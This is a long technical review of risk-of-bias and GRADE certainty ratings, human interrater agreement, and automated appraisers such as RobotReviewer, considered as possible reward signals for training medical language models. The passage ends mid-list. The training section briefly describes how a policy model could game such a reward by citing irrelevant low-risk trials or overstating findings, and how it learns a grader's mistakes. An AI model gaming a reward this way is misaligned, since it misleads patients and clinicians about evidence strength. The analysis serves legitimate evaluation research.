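# Language models as automated assessors of risk of bias and certainty of evidence, and their use as reward signals in medical answer training

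## Risk of bias, certainty of evidence and reward signals

In a systematic review, researchers search for every trial that bears on a medical question, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the results. They rate each trial's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth. They also rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how much confidence the whole collection of studies deserves on a given outcome. Both ratings take time and usually two people. Researchers have tested software on these tasks since 2015 and general language models such as ChatGPT and Claude since 2023. Some developers of medical language models have also begun to reward evidence quality in training, so an automated appraiser (any software that produces such ratings) could end up being used to grade another model's answers.

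*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook of the review organisation Cochrane, includes an example table on whether probiotics prevent the diarrhoea that antibiotics can cause in children. In seven trials with 1,474 children under five, 22.3% of those not given probiotics had diarrhoea, compared with 8.9% of those given them. The effect is large, but many children dropped out of follow-up and their outcomes are unknown, so the table's conclusion is that probiotics "probably" reduce diarrhoea. For children over five, the evidence is weaker and the conclusion is that probiotics "may" reduce it.

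Rewarding a language model for agreeing with doctors or guidelines can obscure differences in the strength of the evidence. For example, a doctor who favours probiotics might recommend them for two age groups, even though the finding is fairly solid for one and shaky for the other. A model that answered yes for both would get full marks without showing that difference. Professional opinion also changes when new trials overturn it, and a model trained only to match opinion can't identify which parts are fragile. A grade of the evidence rests on things that someone else can check, such as how many children dropped out and how wide the margin of error is. This is a decent case for rewarding models for grading evidence, but not a complete one, because the grades are also professional judgements on which trained reviewers often differ, and a doctor treating a patient has to act even when certainty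 is low.

### Rating one trial: RoB 1 and RoB 2

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups start out alike on average. Risk-of-bias tools list the ways a trial can lose this advantage. Cochrane published its first such tool, now known as RoB 1, in 2008. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a history of these tools, lists the six domains (sources of bias that reviewers rate separately) that RoB 1's designers planned: sequence generation (how the trialists produced the random order), allocation concealment (whether they kept recruiters from foreseeing it), blinding, incomplete outcome data, selective reporting of outcomes, and a last category for any other problem. Many reviewers split blinding into two items, as in *Effects of Acute Heat and Cold Exposures at Rest or during Exercise*, and rate the resulting seven items as low, unclear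 or high risk.

The 2019 revision, RoB 2, has five domains, and reviewers may not add others. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes what each domain covers. The last column of the table below gives the nearest RoB 1 items, though some match only loosely.

| RoB 2 domain | What reviewers look for | Nearest RoB 1 items |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A sequence that was not random or that recruiters could foresee; group differences too large for chance | Sequence generation, allocation concealment |
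| Deviations from intended interventions | Changes of treatment that arose because of the trial itself; analyses that move or drop participants | Blinding of participants and staff |
| Missing outcome data | Outcomes whose absence may depend on what they would have been | Incomplete outcome data |
| Measurement of the outcome | Assessors who knew the treatment and could have let it colour their assessment | Blinding of outcome assessment |
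| Selection of the reported result | A figure that the trialists picked from several because of how it came out | Selective outcome reporting, in part |

Two cases show why these matter. In a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, the 589 patients admitted on odd dates got the new drug and the 442 admitted on even dates got conventional treatment. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the full guidance to the tool, cites this imbalance as a reason to suspect that investigators steered patients towards the drug. The second case, a hypothetical one, concerns missing data. Of 1,000 people in a treatment group, 900 have a recorded outcome, and 18 of them (2%) died. If 20 of the 100 missing people also died, the true death rate is 3.8%, nearly double the published rate, even though only a tenth of the outcomes are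 missing. For this reason the handbook chapter rejects any fixed cut-off for an acceptable amount of missing data.

RoB 2 changed the unit that reviewers rate from the whole trial to a single result. Cochrane gives the example of a trial whose figure for deaths at the end of treatment is at low risk of bias while its figure for deaths two years later is at high risk. The middle category also changed, from "unclear" in RoB 1, which means that the reviewer could not determine the risk, to "some concerns" in RoB 2, which means a moderate degree of worry. Most Cochrane reviews from before 2019 used RoB 1, so the reference standard (the human ratings against which an appraiser is scored) differs depending on whether a researcher uses old or new reviews.

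The largest change is the signalling question, a more or less factual question that reviewers answer with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. A fixed algorithm then turns the answers into a proposed rating for the domain. The measurement domain makes a good example because its algorithm is short. Consider a trial that compares acupuncture with no treatment and has patients report their pain at the end of the course. The reviewer works through five questions:

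1. Was the method of measuring the outcome inappropriate? No, if the trial used an ordinary, validated pain scale.
2. Could measurement have differed between the groups? No, if both groups filled in the same scale at the same time.
3. Did the outcome assessors know who received what? Yes. When patients report their own pain, the patients are the assessors, and they know whether anyone put needles in them.
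4. Could that knowledge have influenced the assessment? Yes, since pain is a matter of report.
5. Is it likely that it did? Probably yes. People who went through a course of acupuncture may expect relief, and people who got nothing may expect none.

These answers lead to a proposed rating of high risk. If the fifth answer were "probably no", the proposed rating would drop to some concerns. If the outcome had been death from any cause, the fourth answer would have been no and the rating low, even though everyone knew who got the needles. A convincing sham treatment would have ended the questions at the third, also with a low rating. The rating in the original case therefore depends on the last answer, which is a guess about what patients believed that the trial report will rarely settle.

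Reviewers also need judgement when a paper omits information. The algorithm treats a missing answer as "yes" when the question is whether outcome assessors knew the treatment, but as "no" when it is whether the measurement method was inappropriate. Higgins and colleagues want reviewers to use "no information" sparingly. They expect the answer "probably yes" to the question about a random sequence when an experienced trials unit runs a large trial and publishes it in a journal with a strict word limit, even if the paper never describes the sequence. A human or machine reviewer that relies only on the text will answer that question incorrectly.

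A result is at low risk of bias overall only if all five domains are low, and at high risk if any domain is high. The acupuncture trial is therefore at high risk however good its randomisation was. If at least one domain is rated "some concerns" and none is high, the overall rating is also "some concerns". Reviewers may raise it to high if several such domains together substantially lower their confidence in the result, but no rule sets how many that takes. They may also override any proposed rating if they write down why.

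Cochrane recommends a separate tool, ROBINS-I, for studies without randomisation. Sterne, Hernán and colleagues explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* that reviewers using the tool first describe a hypothetical randomised trial of the same treatments in the same people, then judge the study against it. The tool's domains include confounding (differences between the groups that themselves affect the outcome). The ROBINS-I V2 development group (2024) has added algorithms like those of RoB 2.

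### Rating a body of evidence: GRADE

Risk of bias is one of several factors that determine the certainty of evidence. Reviewers rate certainty separately for each outcome using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. A body of randomised trials starts at high and a body of observational studies at low. Observational evidence may start at high when reviewers have used ROBINS-I, but Schünemann and colleagues expect it to lose two levels for confounding and selection in nearly every case, which brings it down to low.

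Reviewers can then rate the evidence down for five reasons, by one level for a serious problem and usually two for a very serious one:

- Risk of bias in the studies that contribute to the result.
- Inconsistency, when the studies give widely different answers and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes are not quite those in the question.
- Imprecision, when few participants or few events leave a wide margin of error.
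- Publication bias, when studies with disappointing results have probably stayed in a drawer.

Three reasons for rating up the certainty of evidence apply mostly to observational studies. The first is a large effect. Cyclists with helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury (odds ratio 0.31), which Schünemann and colleagues consider enough to raise the certainty of that evidence from low to moderate. The second is a dose-response gradient, as with the painkiller rofecoxib, where the relative risk of cardiovascular events was 1.33 at doses under 25 mg a day and 2.19 above that. The third is the unusual case in which every plausible bias works against the finding. If only the sicker patients got a treatment and still did better, the real effect is probably larger than the observed one.

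In the probiotics table, the evidence for older children drops two levels, from high certainty to low. It starts at high because it comes from randomised trials, four of them with 624 children in total. Heavy loss to follow-up lowers it to moderate. Imprecision then lowers it to low, because the trials recorded few cases of diarrhoea and the result is uncertain. The combined risk ratio (the risk with probiotics divided by the risk without) is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.21. That range runs from 5.3 fewer cases per hundred children to 2.4 more, so the data are compatible with both a useful treatment and a slightly harmful one. The evidence for under-fives had the same dropout problem but a much narrower interval, 0.29 to 0.55, so it stayed at moderate, which is worded as "probably" rather than the "may" used for low certainty.

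More trials do not necessarily make evidence more certain. HealthDay's *Adjunct exercise may aid depression symptoms* (2026) describes a Cochrane review in which 57 trials comparing exercise with no treatment or a control intervention showed a fair-sized benefit with a narrow confidence interval. The reviewers still rated the certainty of that evidence as low. Cochrane reports moderate certainty from only ten trials comparing exercise with psychological therapy. A model that judged certainty by the number of trials would have ranked these two comparisons in the wrong order.

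The step from RoB 2 to GRADE also leaves room for judgement. A body of evidence at high risk of bias may lose one level or two, and one with some concerns may lose one or none. The same studies can also receive different grades depending on the claim being assessed, which is even harder for a machine to handle. *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) gives the example of six observational studies in which people who ate breakfast cereal died less often (risk ratio 0.85). If the question is whether eating cereal prevents death, the evidence starts at low certainty because randomised trials would be the right design, then drops to very low because the studies disagree. If the question is only whether cereal eaters die less often, for whatever reason, observational studies are the right design, so the evidence starts at high and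 the same deduction lowers it to moderate. An appraiser therefore has to identify which claim an answer makes before it can grade the certainty of that claim properly.

### Measuring agreement

Since nobody has an instrument that reads off the true risk of bias, researchers score an automated appraiser by its agreement with human reviewers. Percentage agreement is the simplest measure and can mislead badly. Take 100 trials that a human and an appraiser have each rated as low risk or not low:

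| First set | Appraiser: low | Appraiser: not low |
|---|---|---|
| Human: low | 70 | 10 |
| Human: not low | 10 | 10 |

| Second set | Appraiser: low | Appraiser: not low |
|---|---|---|
| Human: low | 40 | 10 |
| Human: not low | 10 | 40 |

Agreement is 80% in both. But in the first set each rater calls 80 trials low, so two raters who handed out their ratings at random in those proportions would still agree on 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In the second set they would agree on 50%. Cohen's κ subtracts this expected agreement:

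κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the first set, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. For the second, it is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.60. On the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventions and don't show whether a given κ is good enough for a particular purpose.

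With three ordered ratings, confusing "low" with "high" is worse than confusing "low" with "some concerns". Weighted κ accounts for this by penalizing disagreements more when the two ratings are further apart, and comparing the total penalty with the total expected by chance. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) used weighted κ in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* to test Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, on RoB 2.

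Some researchers dislike how far κ falls when one rating dominates, and prefer Gwet's coefficient. For two categories, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of trials that the two raters put in one of them. The first set then scores about 0.71 and the second still 0.60, which reverses their order under κ. But an appraiser that called all 100 trials in the first set low risk, without reading any, would agree with the human on 80 of them. Its κ would be 0, and its Gwet coefficient would be about 0.76, higher than the 0.71 of the appraiser that found some of the problem trials.

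Sensitivity and specificity make this sort of appraiser easy to detect. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk trials that the appraiser flags, and specificity is the share of other trials that it leaves unflagged. If "not low" is the class to flag in the tables above, the first appraiser has a sensitivity of 50% (10 of 20) and a specificity of 87.5%, while the second has 80% for both. The appraiser that rates every trial low has a sensitivity of zero. Studies differ in which ratings they count as a flag, so their figures are comparable only when they flag the same ratings.

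### Where an appraiser could enter training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a question, often several at a time. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often call the grader a "verifier" when it checks answers against a fixed standard, such as a known correct result. The reward can depend on the final answer alone, or the grader can score individual reasoning steps, which gives a process reward. In either case, training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so if the grader regularly makes the same mistake, the policy will tend to learn it.

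An appraiser could supply part of the reward in two places. First, it could rate the evidence that an answer cites. If the policy answers the probiotics question and names two trials, the appraiser rates both for risk of bias, and the reward rises when the ratings are good. This needs only trial-level appraisal, where most of the testing has been done. But this part of the reward would be just as high if the policy cited a trial at low risk of bias that had little to do with the question, or cited the right trials and overstated their findings.

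The appraiser can also set the certainty level that the answer should state. For example, if it rates the evidence for children over five as low certainty, the grader checks that the answer uses "may" rather than "does". This is much closer to what a patient or doctor needs from the answer. It is also harder, because the appraiser has to complete a full GRADE rating with the right set of studies and the right reading of the claim, and any error directly affects how confident the policy learns to sound. For questions that a recent Cochrane review covers, a developer could take the level from the review instead. The appraiser is useful for the remaining questions, but these have no published rating to check it against.

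## How far human appraisers agree, and what their ratings predict

Researchers score automated appraisers against human ratings, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well two humans agree on the same trials. Colleagues who share written rules often agree fairly well, while teams that have never communicated often don't.

### Agreement on RoB 1

Hartling, Hamm and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, had two reviewers rate 154 trials. Their κ was 0.79 for sequence generation but only 0.24 to 0.37 for most other domains. Then four research centres each had a pair of reviewers rate the same 30 trials and resolve their differences by discussion. The four pairs' consensus ratings agreed less well with each other than the two individuals' ratings had. κ was 0.60 for sequence generation, 0.27 to 0.37 for allocation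 concealment and other sources of bias, and below 0.10 for everything else.

Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, used a method closer to the way researchers now test software. Six reviewers, working in pairs, re-rated 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews without seeing Cochrane's ratings. They had practised on ten other trials and followed written decision rules. The reviewers agreed with each other on the overall rating with a κ of 0.55, but their consensus ratings agreed with Cochrane's with a κ of only 0.02.

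Part of that gap comes from how the two groups used the scale. Of the 108 trials with an overall rating from both, the Cochrane authors rated 66 high risk, 9 low and 33 unclear, while the panel rated 31 high, 3 low and 74 unclear. Given these totals, the groups could have agreed on at most 67 trials, which limits an unweighted κ to about 0.38 however well they judged each trial. The study used a weighted κ, for which the limit is somewhat different. A similar limit applies to any appraiser that differs from its reference standard only in being stricter or more cautious.

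Agreement can also be measured from trials that appear in more than one Cochrane review, because separate teams rated them for their own reviews. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2019) found 1,604 such trials. Ratings agreed for 81% of trials on sequence generation and 57% on incomplete outcome data. Only 8 of the 273 disagreements on sequence generation were between low and high risk, and most of the rest were between low and unclear. For incomplete outcome data, 190 of 578 disagreements were between low and high.

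Two other studies of overlapping reviews report κ. *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews* (Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues, 2020) covered 376 trials in 53 reviews on tobacco, and *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* covered 74 physical therapy trials. The table lists them alongside the panel study.

| RoB 1 item | Within the panel (Armijo-Olivo and colleagues) | Panel against Cochrane (Armijo-Olivo and colleagues) | Between tobacco reviews (Könsgen and colleagues) | Between physical therapy reviews (*Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*) |
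|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.56 | 0.15 | not calculable | −0.04 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 | not calculable | 0.45 |

Separate teams agree consistently well only on sequence generation. Their agreement on allocation concealment ranges from 0.30 to 0.82, and both extremes come from the same field of medicine, so no single figure describes it. A software test that reports only on randomisation will therefore show better results than one that covers missing data, regardless of which software is tested.

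Appraisers agree less on overall ratings than on individual domains, because a disagreement on any one domain can change the overall rating. *Inconsistencies in risk of bias scores* covers studies of occupational health programmes that help people return to work. Of 38 studies with overall ratings in more than one review, only five received the same rating every time, and another five received low, moderate and high ratings from different reviews. Five of 38 is low, even allowing for the fact that some studies in this collection appeared in as many as nine reviews, which makes unanimous ratings less likely.

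### Agreement on RoB 2

Agreement was low in the first results for RoB 2, although Bertizzolo and colleagues had hoped that its signalling questions would leave less room for subjectivity. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters independently apply the tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.16 for the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24).

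Agreement varied by domain, as it had under RoB 1. κ was 0.45 for the randomisation process, 0.22 for missing outcome data and 0.30 for selection of the reported result. For deviations from intended interventions, κ was 0.04 when the raters judged the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 0.21 when they judged the effect of adhering to it. Each assessment took 28 minutes on average. The raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews, and they attributed their difficulties to the new terminology, the wording of the questions and their limited knowledge of the medical subjects.

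Later papers use this as a benchmark. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, give 0.15 to 0.20 as the typical κ for trained human reviewers using RoB 2. That fits Minozzi's figure, but one group of four raters is a narrow basis for a general human standard. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, give a range of 16% to 81% for human agreement. The upper end matches Bertizzolo's raw percentage for sequence generation, and the lower end looks like Minozzi's κ of 0.16 written as a percentage. If so, the range mixes raw agreement with κ. If the three ratings were equally common, a κ of 0.16 would mean raw agreement of about 44%. Software that agrees with reviewers on half of all trials would then exceed the lowest human figure by about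 6 percentage points, rather than the 34 that the range suggests.

Preparation can improve agreement between raters. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) describes how four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials in a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a calibration exercise on five trials, κ for the overall rating was −0.15, worse than chance, and each trial took nearly three hours. The team then wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions for this disease and treatment. The exercise and the instructions took about 40 hours in total. With the instructions, κ was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the time per trial fell to 41 minutes. The improvement is probably real, but 11 trials is a small number, and some of the improvement could come from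 practice or from easier trials.

### Why raters differ

Bertizzolo and colleagues checked half of their sample by hand to find the cause of each disagreement. Sometimes one team had more information, usually because it had written to the trialists. This explained 24% of disagreements on sequence generation and 19% on allocation concealment, but no more than 4% on the other items. Far more often, both teams had the same information but interpreted it differently, which explained 65% of disagreements on sequence generation and 90% on blinding of participants and staff.

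Poor reporting caused many of these different readings. When a paper says only that patients were "randomised", some reviewers assume a proper method and others rate the trial unclear. One trial used sequentially numbered, sealed envelopes for allocation. One review rated this low risk, and another rated it unclear because the paper didn't say whether the envelopes were opaque. The two ratings reflect different policies on how much to assume, rather than mistakes, and a reviewer or program that follows one policy will keep disagreeing with a reference standard that follows the other.

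Other disagreements would remain even if trials were reported perfectly. If a treatment such as exercise makes blinding impossible, some reviewers rate the trial high risk because participants knew what they were getting, and others rate it low because the trialists couldn't have done better. This explained 36% of the differences in interpretation on blinding of participants and staff. Another 21% came from disagreements over outcomes such as death that knowledge of the treatment is unlikely to affect. For missing data, reviewers most often disagreed about how much was acceptable. One review rated a trial with 10% withdrawals low risk, while another rated the same trial high because people had dropped out after randomisation. Some reviewers also made mistakes, such as confusing allocation concealment with blinding.

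Teams may also disagree because they are rating different outcomes. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews in Armijo-Olivo's study didn't clearly specify which outcome their ratings referred to, and eight combined all outcomes into a single assessment. The panel rated one outcome per trial, so this may explain some of its disagreement with Cochrane. RoB 2 ratings each cover a single result, which avoids this problem only if the second rater knows which result the first one rated.

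Agreement also depends on local rules, which make ratings more consistent within a team but less consistent with those of teams that use different rules. Armijo-Olivo's panel, for example, didn't look for trial protocols, and it rated selective reporting as high risk if more than 70% of the secondary outcomes were missing from either the methods or the results. Another team could reasonably choose a different threshold.

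da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, tested the effect of rules and training in a small experiment. They randomly assigned four doctoral students with no experience of risk-of-bias assessment to two kinds of training, two students to each, and had them rate 56 trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis using RoB 1. One pair got an hour's lecture. The other got the lecture plus detailed instructions and feedback on ten practice trials, about eight hours in all. Within the first pair, κ ranged from 0 to 0.38 across items. Within the second, it ranged from 0.93 to 1.00.

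The students' agreement with two experienced raters improved less. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 with the lecture alone and from 0.41 to 0.90 with full training. On blinding of outcome assessors, the fully trained students agreed perfectly with each other, but their agreement with the experts was only 0.41. The students had all learned to apply the same rule, which was slightly different from the one the experts applied. Even the higher scores slightly overstate the students' accuracy, because the experts used the same written instructions and one of them had trained the students.

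A different response is to make the tool simpler. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, blame RoB 2's low reliability partly on its terminology and on algorithms with up to seven signalling questions per domain. Their alternative has six core items, and for each the reviewer first judges what happened in the trial and then how much bias it could have caused. In testing, four of the first five junior reviewers got an item on intention-to-treat analysis wrong, so the developers dropped the item from the core list. (Intention-to-treat analysis keeps patients in the group they were assigned to.) Choosing items partly for ease of use makes the tool easier to apply consistently, but higher agreement wouldn't by itself mean better detection of bias.

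### Agreement on GRADE

Published figures for GRADE look better. Mustafa and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, had 25 people rate the certainty of evidence for 16 outcomes. Working through the GRADE factors seems to help raters agree. The reliability of two raters was about 0.3 when they gave only an overall impression, and rose to 0.66 among students of research methods and 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group when they used the factors.

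These conditions were favourable, though, because the raters had completed two training exercises, many belonged to the group that developed GRADE, and all were judging evidence that someone had already found and combined. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman and colleagues, 2013) tested a closely related system used by a US government programme. Experienced reviewers could reach very different grades from the same evidence, especially when it mixed randomised and observational studies or was poorly suited to meta-analysis. An appraiser that starts from a medical question and gathers its own studies faces conditions more like those in the second study than those in the first.

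### Do flawed trials give different results?

Agreement shows only that raters apply a tool in the same way. To test whether the ratings track actual bias, researchers use meta-epidemiology, which compares the results of trials with and without a given flaw across many meta-analyses. If unblinded trials in one meta-analysis give an odds ratio of 0.60 for a bad outcome and blinded trials give 0.75, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80, meaning that the unblinded trials show a larger benefit. Averaging this ratio over many meta-analyses estimates how much the flaw typically exaggerates benefits.

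Savović and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates from randomized, controlled trials*, compared effect estimates from 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.89 for trials with an inadequate or unclear random sequence, 0.93 for inadequate or unclear allocation concealment, and 0.87 for trials without clear double blinding, where a ratio below 1 means that these trials reported larger benefits. These modest exaggerations were larger when the outcome was subjective. They suggest that the ratings track real bias on average.

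*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), known as MetaBLIND, complicates the earlier findings on blinding. It examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, analysed the blinding of patients, care providers and outcome assessors separately, and found no average difference for any of them. For unblinded assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. For unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, as in an acupuncture trial that measures pain, it was 0.91, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34. That interval includes both severe exaggeration and none, so this result doesn't show whether such a trial deserves its high-risk rating.

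An average ratio near 1 does not show that blinding is unimportant. Unblinded trials also differ from blinded ones in size, funding and the patients they enrol, and these differences can hide an effect or create one. The average can also conceal exaggeration in some fields and the reverse in others. Some studies avoid the differences between trials by comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) identified 21 trials that had used both. Unblinded assessors gave more favourable results, with a ratio of 0.64. But trialists probably use both kinds of assessor when they already suspect a problem, so this figure may overstate the bias in trials in general.

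Meta-epidemiology also depends on the judgements it is supposed to check, because someone has to decide which trials have the flaw. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues warn that meta-epidemiological studies can reach different results depending on which research group rated the trials. Random misclassification usually pulls the ratio towards 1, so a flaw that matters can appear harmless because raters can't identify it reliably. An average bias in a category also doesn't show that any particular trial in it is biased. Wang and colleagues treated this kind of evidence cautiously, making an empirical link with effect size one of six criteria for including an item in their tool, none of them essential.

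### Do GRADE levels predict which estimates will last?

New trials should be unlikely to change an estimate much when certainty is high, but may well do so when it is low. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades*. They took Cochrane findings with high-certainty evidence and prepared 160 documents representing different levels of evidence on the same questions. Pairs of professional reviewers graded each document, and the researchers then checked whether its estimate agreed with the high-certainty finding.

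The grades barely separated estimates that held up from those that didn't. Their concordance index was between 0.56 and 0.58, where random grades would give 0.50. This index is the probability that an estimate that held up had a better grade than one that didn't, with ties counting half. Estimates with high grades held up less often than reviewers expected, and those with low grades held up more often.

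This is a serious result for anyone who would use GRADE levels to set how confident an answer should sound. But the study included only questions that eventually received high-certainty evidence, and early estimates on those questions may have been unusually reliable. The reviewers also used a US variant of GRADE. In addition, a stable estimate can still be wrong. If every trial of a treatment leaves patients unblinded, new trials may repeat the same exaggerated benefit, and a low grade would be right even though the estimate never changed.

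### The ceiling on a measured score

Low human agreement limits how well even a perfect appraiser can score. A simplified case shows by how much. Suppose that half of all trials are truly at high risk, that a human rating is correct with probability h and an appraiser's with probability a, and that their errors are independent and equally common in both directions. Then

κ = (2h − 1)(2a − 1)

For two equally accurate human teams, this becomes (2h − 1)². A κ of 0.16 between them would mean each is right on 70% of trials. A perfect appraiser would then agree with either team on 70% of trials, for a κ of only 0.40. An appraiser that was right on 90% of trials would score 0.32, and one no better than the humans would score 0.16. With 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval around each value extends almost 0.2 in each direction, so a study of that size could easily fail to distinguish a perfect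 appraiser from one no better than the humans. If review-specific instructions raised the κ between human teams to 0.42, a perfect appraiser's κ would rise to about 0.65.

Real ratings have three levels, and a published consensus may be more accurate than one person's rating, so these numbers are only a guide. The assumption of independent errors matters more, because an appraiser that had learned the reviewers' habits, including their mistakes, could score well above 0.40. An appraiser that copied every human rating would have a κ of 1 while being wrong about 30% of the trials, and a test against those ratings would rank it above the appraiser that got every trial right.

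## RobotReviewer, the machine-learning system that came before language models

RobotReviewer was the most studied automated appraiser before language models. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of the field, lists nine studies on automating risk-of-bias assessment, and six of them introduced or used RobotReviewer. The program rated trials with RoB 1. It learned from published ratings, so it could pick up reviewers' mistakes along with their skill. Most of its strengths and weaknesses come from how its developers trained it.

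### Training on Cochrane's ratings

A machine-learning system like RobotReviewer needs documents that people have already labelled. Earlier projects on similar tasks had only 100 to 350 of them, because experts' time is expensive. Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (2015) avoided this expense in *RobotReviewer* by reusing ratings from Cochrane's database. It held more than 5,400 reviews, in which reviewers had rated each trial by domain and often quoted the trial report to justify the rating. The developers searched PubMed for the article behind each entry, matched 52,454 of 67,894 studies, and obtained 12,808 articles as PDFs through university library subscriptions.

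Software then attached Cochrane's ratings to each report and marked every sentence that a reviewer had quoted word for word. This technique, called distant supervision, allows a much larger training set but produces some wrong labels. For example, a sentence that a reviewer relied on but didn't quote is labeled irrelevant. The developers also merged "high" and "unclear" into one class, so the program could only rate a domain as low risk or high/unclear. Reviewers often make the same split when they repeat an analysis using only the low-risk trials.

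The program was a simple one, a support vector machine. It recorded which words and two-word phrases a report contained, ignoring their order and how often they appeared. Training gave each word or phrase a weight. To rate a report, the program added up the weights of those present and gave one rating if the total was below zero and the other if it was zero or more.

In a sentence about randomisation, the word "computer" suggests a computer-generated sequence, a sign of low risk of bias, but it means little elsewhere in a report. Marshall and colleagues therefore had the program first pick out the sentences most likely to bear on a domain, then count the words in those sentences again with separate weights. The program also showed these sentences to users as supporting text.

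The other refinement was to train all the domains jointly. Each word had one weight that all domains shared, which let the program use what it had learned about one domain when rating another. Each word also had a separate weight for each domain, because the same words can support different ratings in different domains. In an example from Cochrane's handbook, a reviewer quotes the phrase "using a table of random numbers" to support a high-risk rating for allocation concealment, and comments that the trialists probably didn't conceal the allocation. The same phrase would support a low-risk rating for sequence generation.

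### Accuracy against a second review

The developers tested the program on trials they had held back, each rated by more than one Cochrane review. They used one review's rating as the reference standard and compared the program's rating and the second review's rating with it. The table also shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common rating. Its last column divides the program's gain in accuracy over guessing by the second review's gain.

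| RoB 1 item | Guessing | RobotReviewer | Second review | Share of the second review's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 59.3% | 73.9% | 84.8% | 57% |
| Allocation concealment | 53.7% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 77% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 50.4% | 73.0% | 78.1% | 82% |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 57.7% | 61.5% | 83.2% | 15% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 60.9% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 40% |
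| Selective reporting | 59.9% | 67.6% | 73.0% | 59% |
| All items | 56.4% | 71.0% | 78.3% | 67% |

Overall, RobotReviewer was about seven percentage points less accurate than a second team of reviewers, a respectable result for a program that ignores word order. The second team's figure may overstate human accuracy, because Cochrane reviews that share a trial often come from the same editorial group and sometimes share authors. On the blinding of outcome assessors, however, RobotReviewer was barely more accurate than guessing.

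RobotReviewer did better on selective reporting than would be expected, given that it never saw the trials' protocols. Reviewers normally detect this problem by comparing the protocol with the published paper. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the program used correlations with other flaws, since trials with weak methods elsewhere also tend to report selectively. A program that works like this can be right fairly often, but it will miss selective reporting in a trial that is otherwise careful.

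The developers also had twenty experienced review authors judge the relevance of the supporting sentences, without telling them whether a person or the program had chosen each one. The program's best sentence was highly relevant for 45.0% of trials, compared with 56.5% for the text that Cochrane's reviewers had quoted. When the program could select three sentences, at least one was highly relevant for 60.4% of trials. This was not statistically different from the 56.5% for the reviewers' quotations, which averaged only 1.3 sentences per trial.

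### Independent evaluations

Other research groups then ran RobotReviewer on trials that human reviewers had rated. The four main evaluations used different reference standards:

- Gates, Vandermeer and colleagues, in *Machine learning tools to expedite citation screening and risk of bias appraisal*, compared it with reviewers' consensus on 1,180 trials from ten reviews and research projects.
- Armijo-Olivo, Craig and Campbell (2020), in *Comparing machine and human reviewers to evaluate the risk of bias*, used the consensus of two reviewers on 372 trials.
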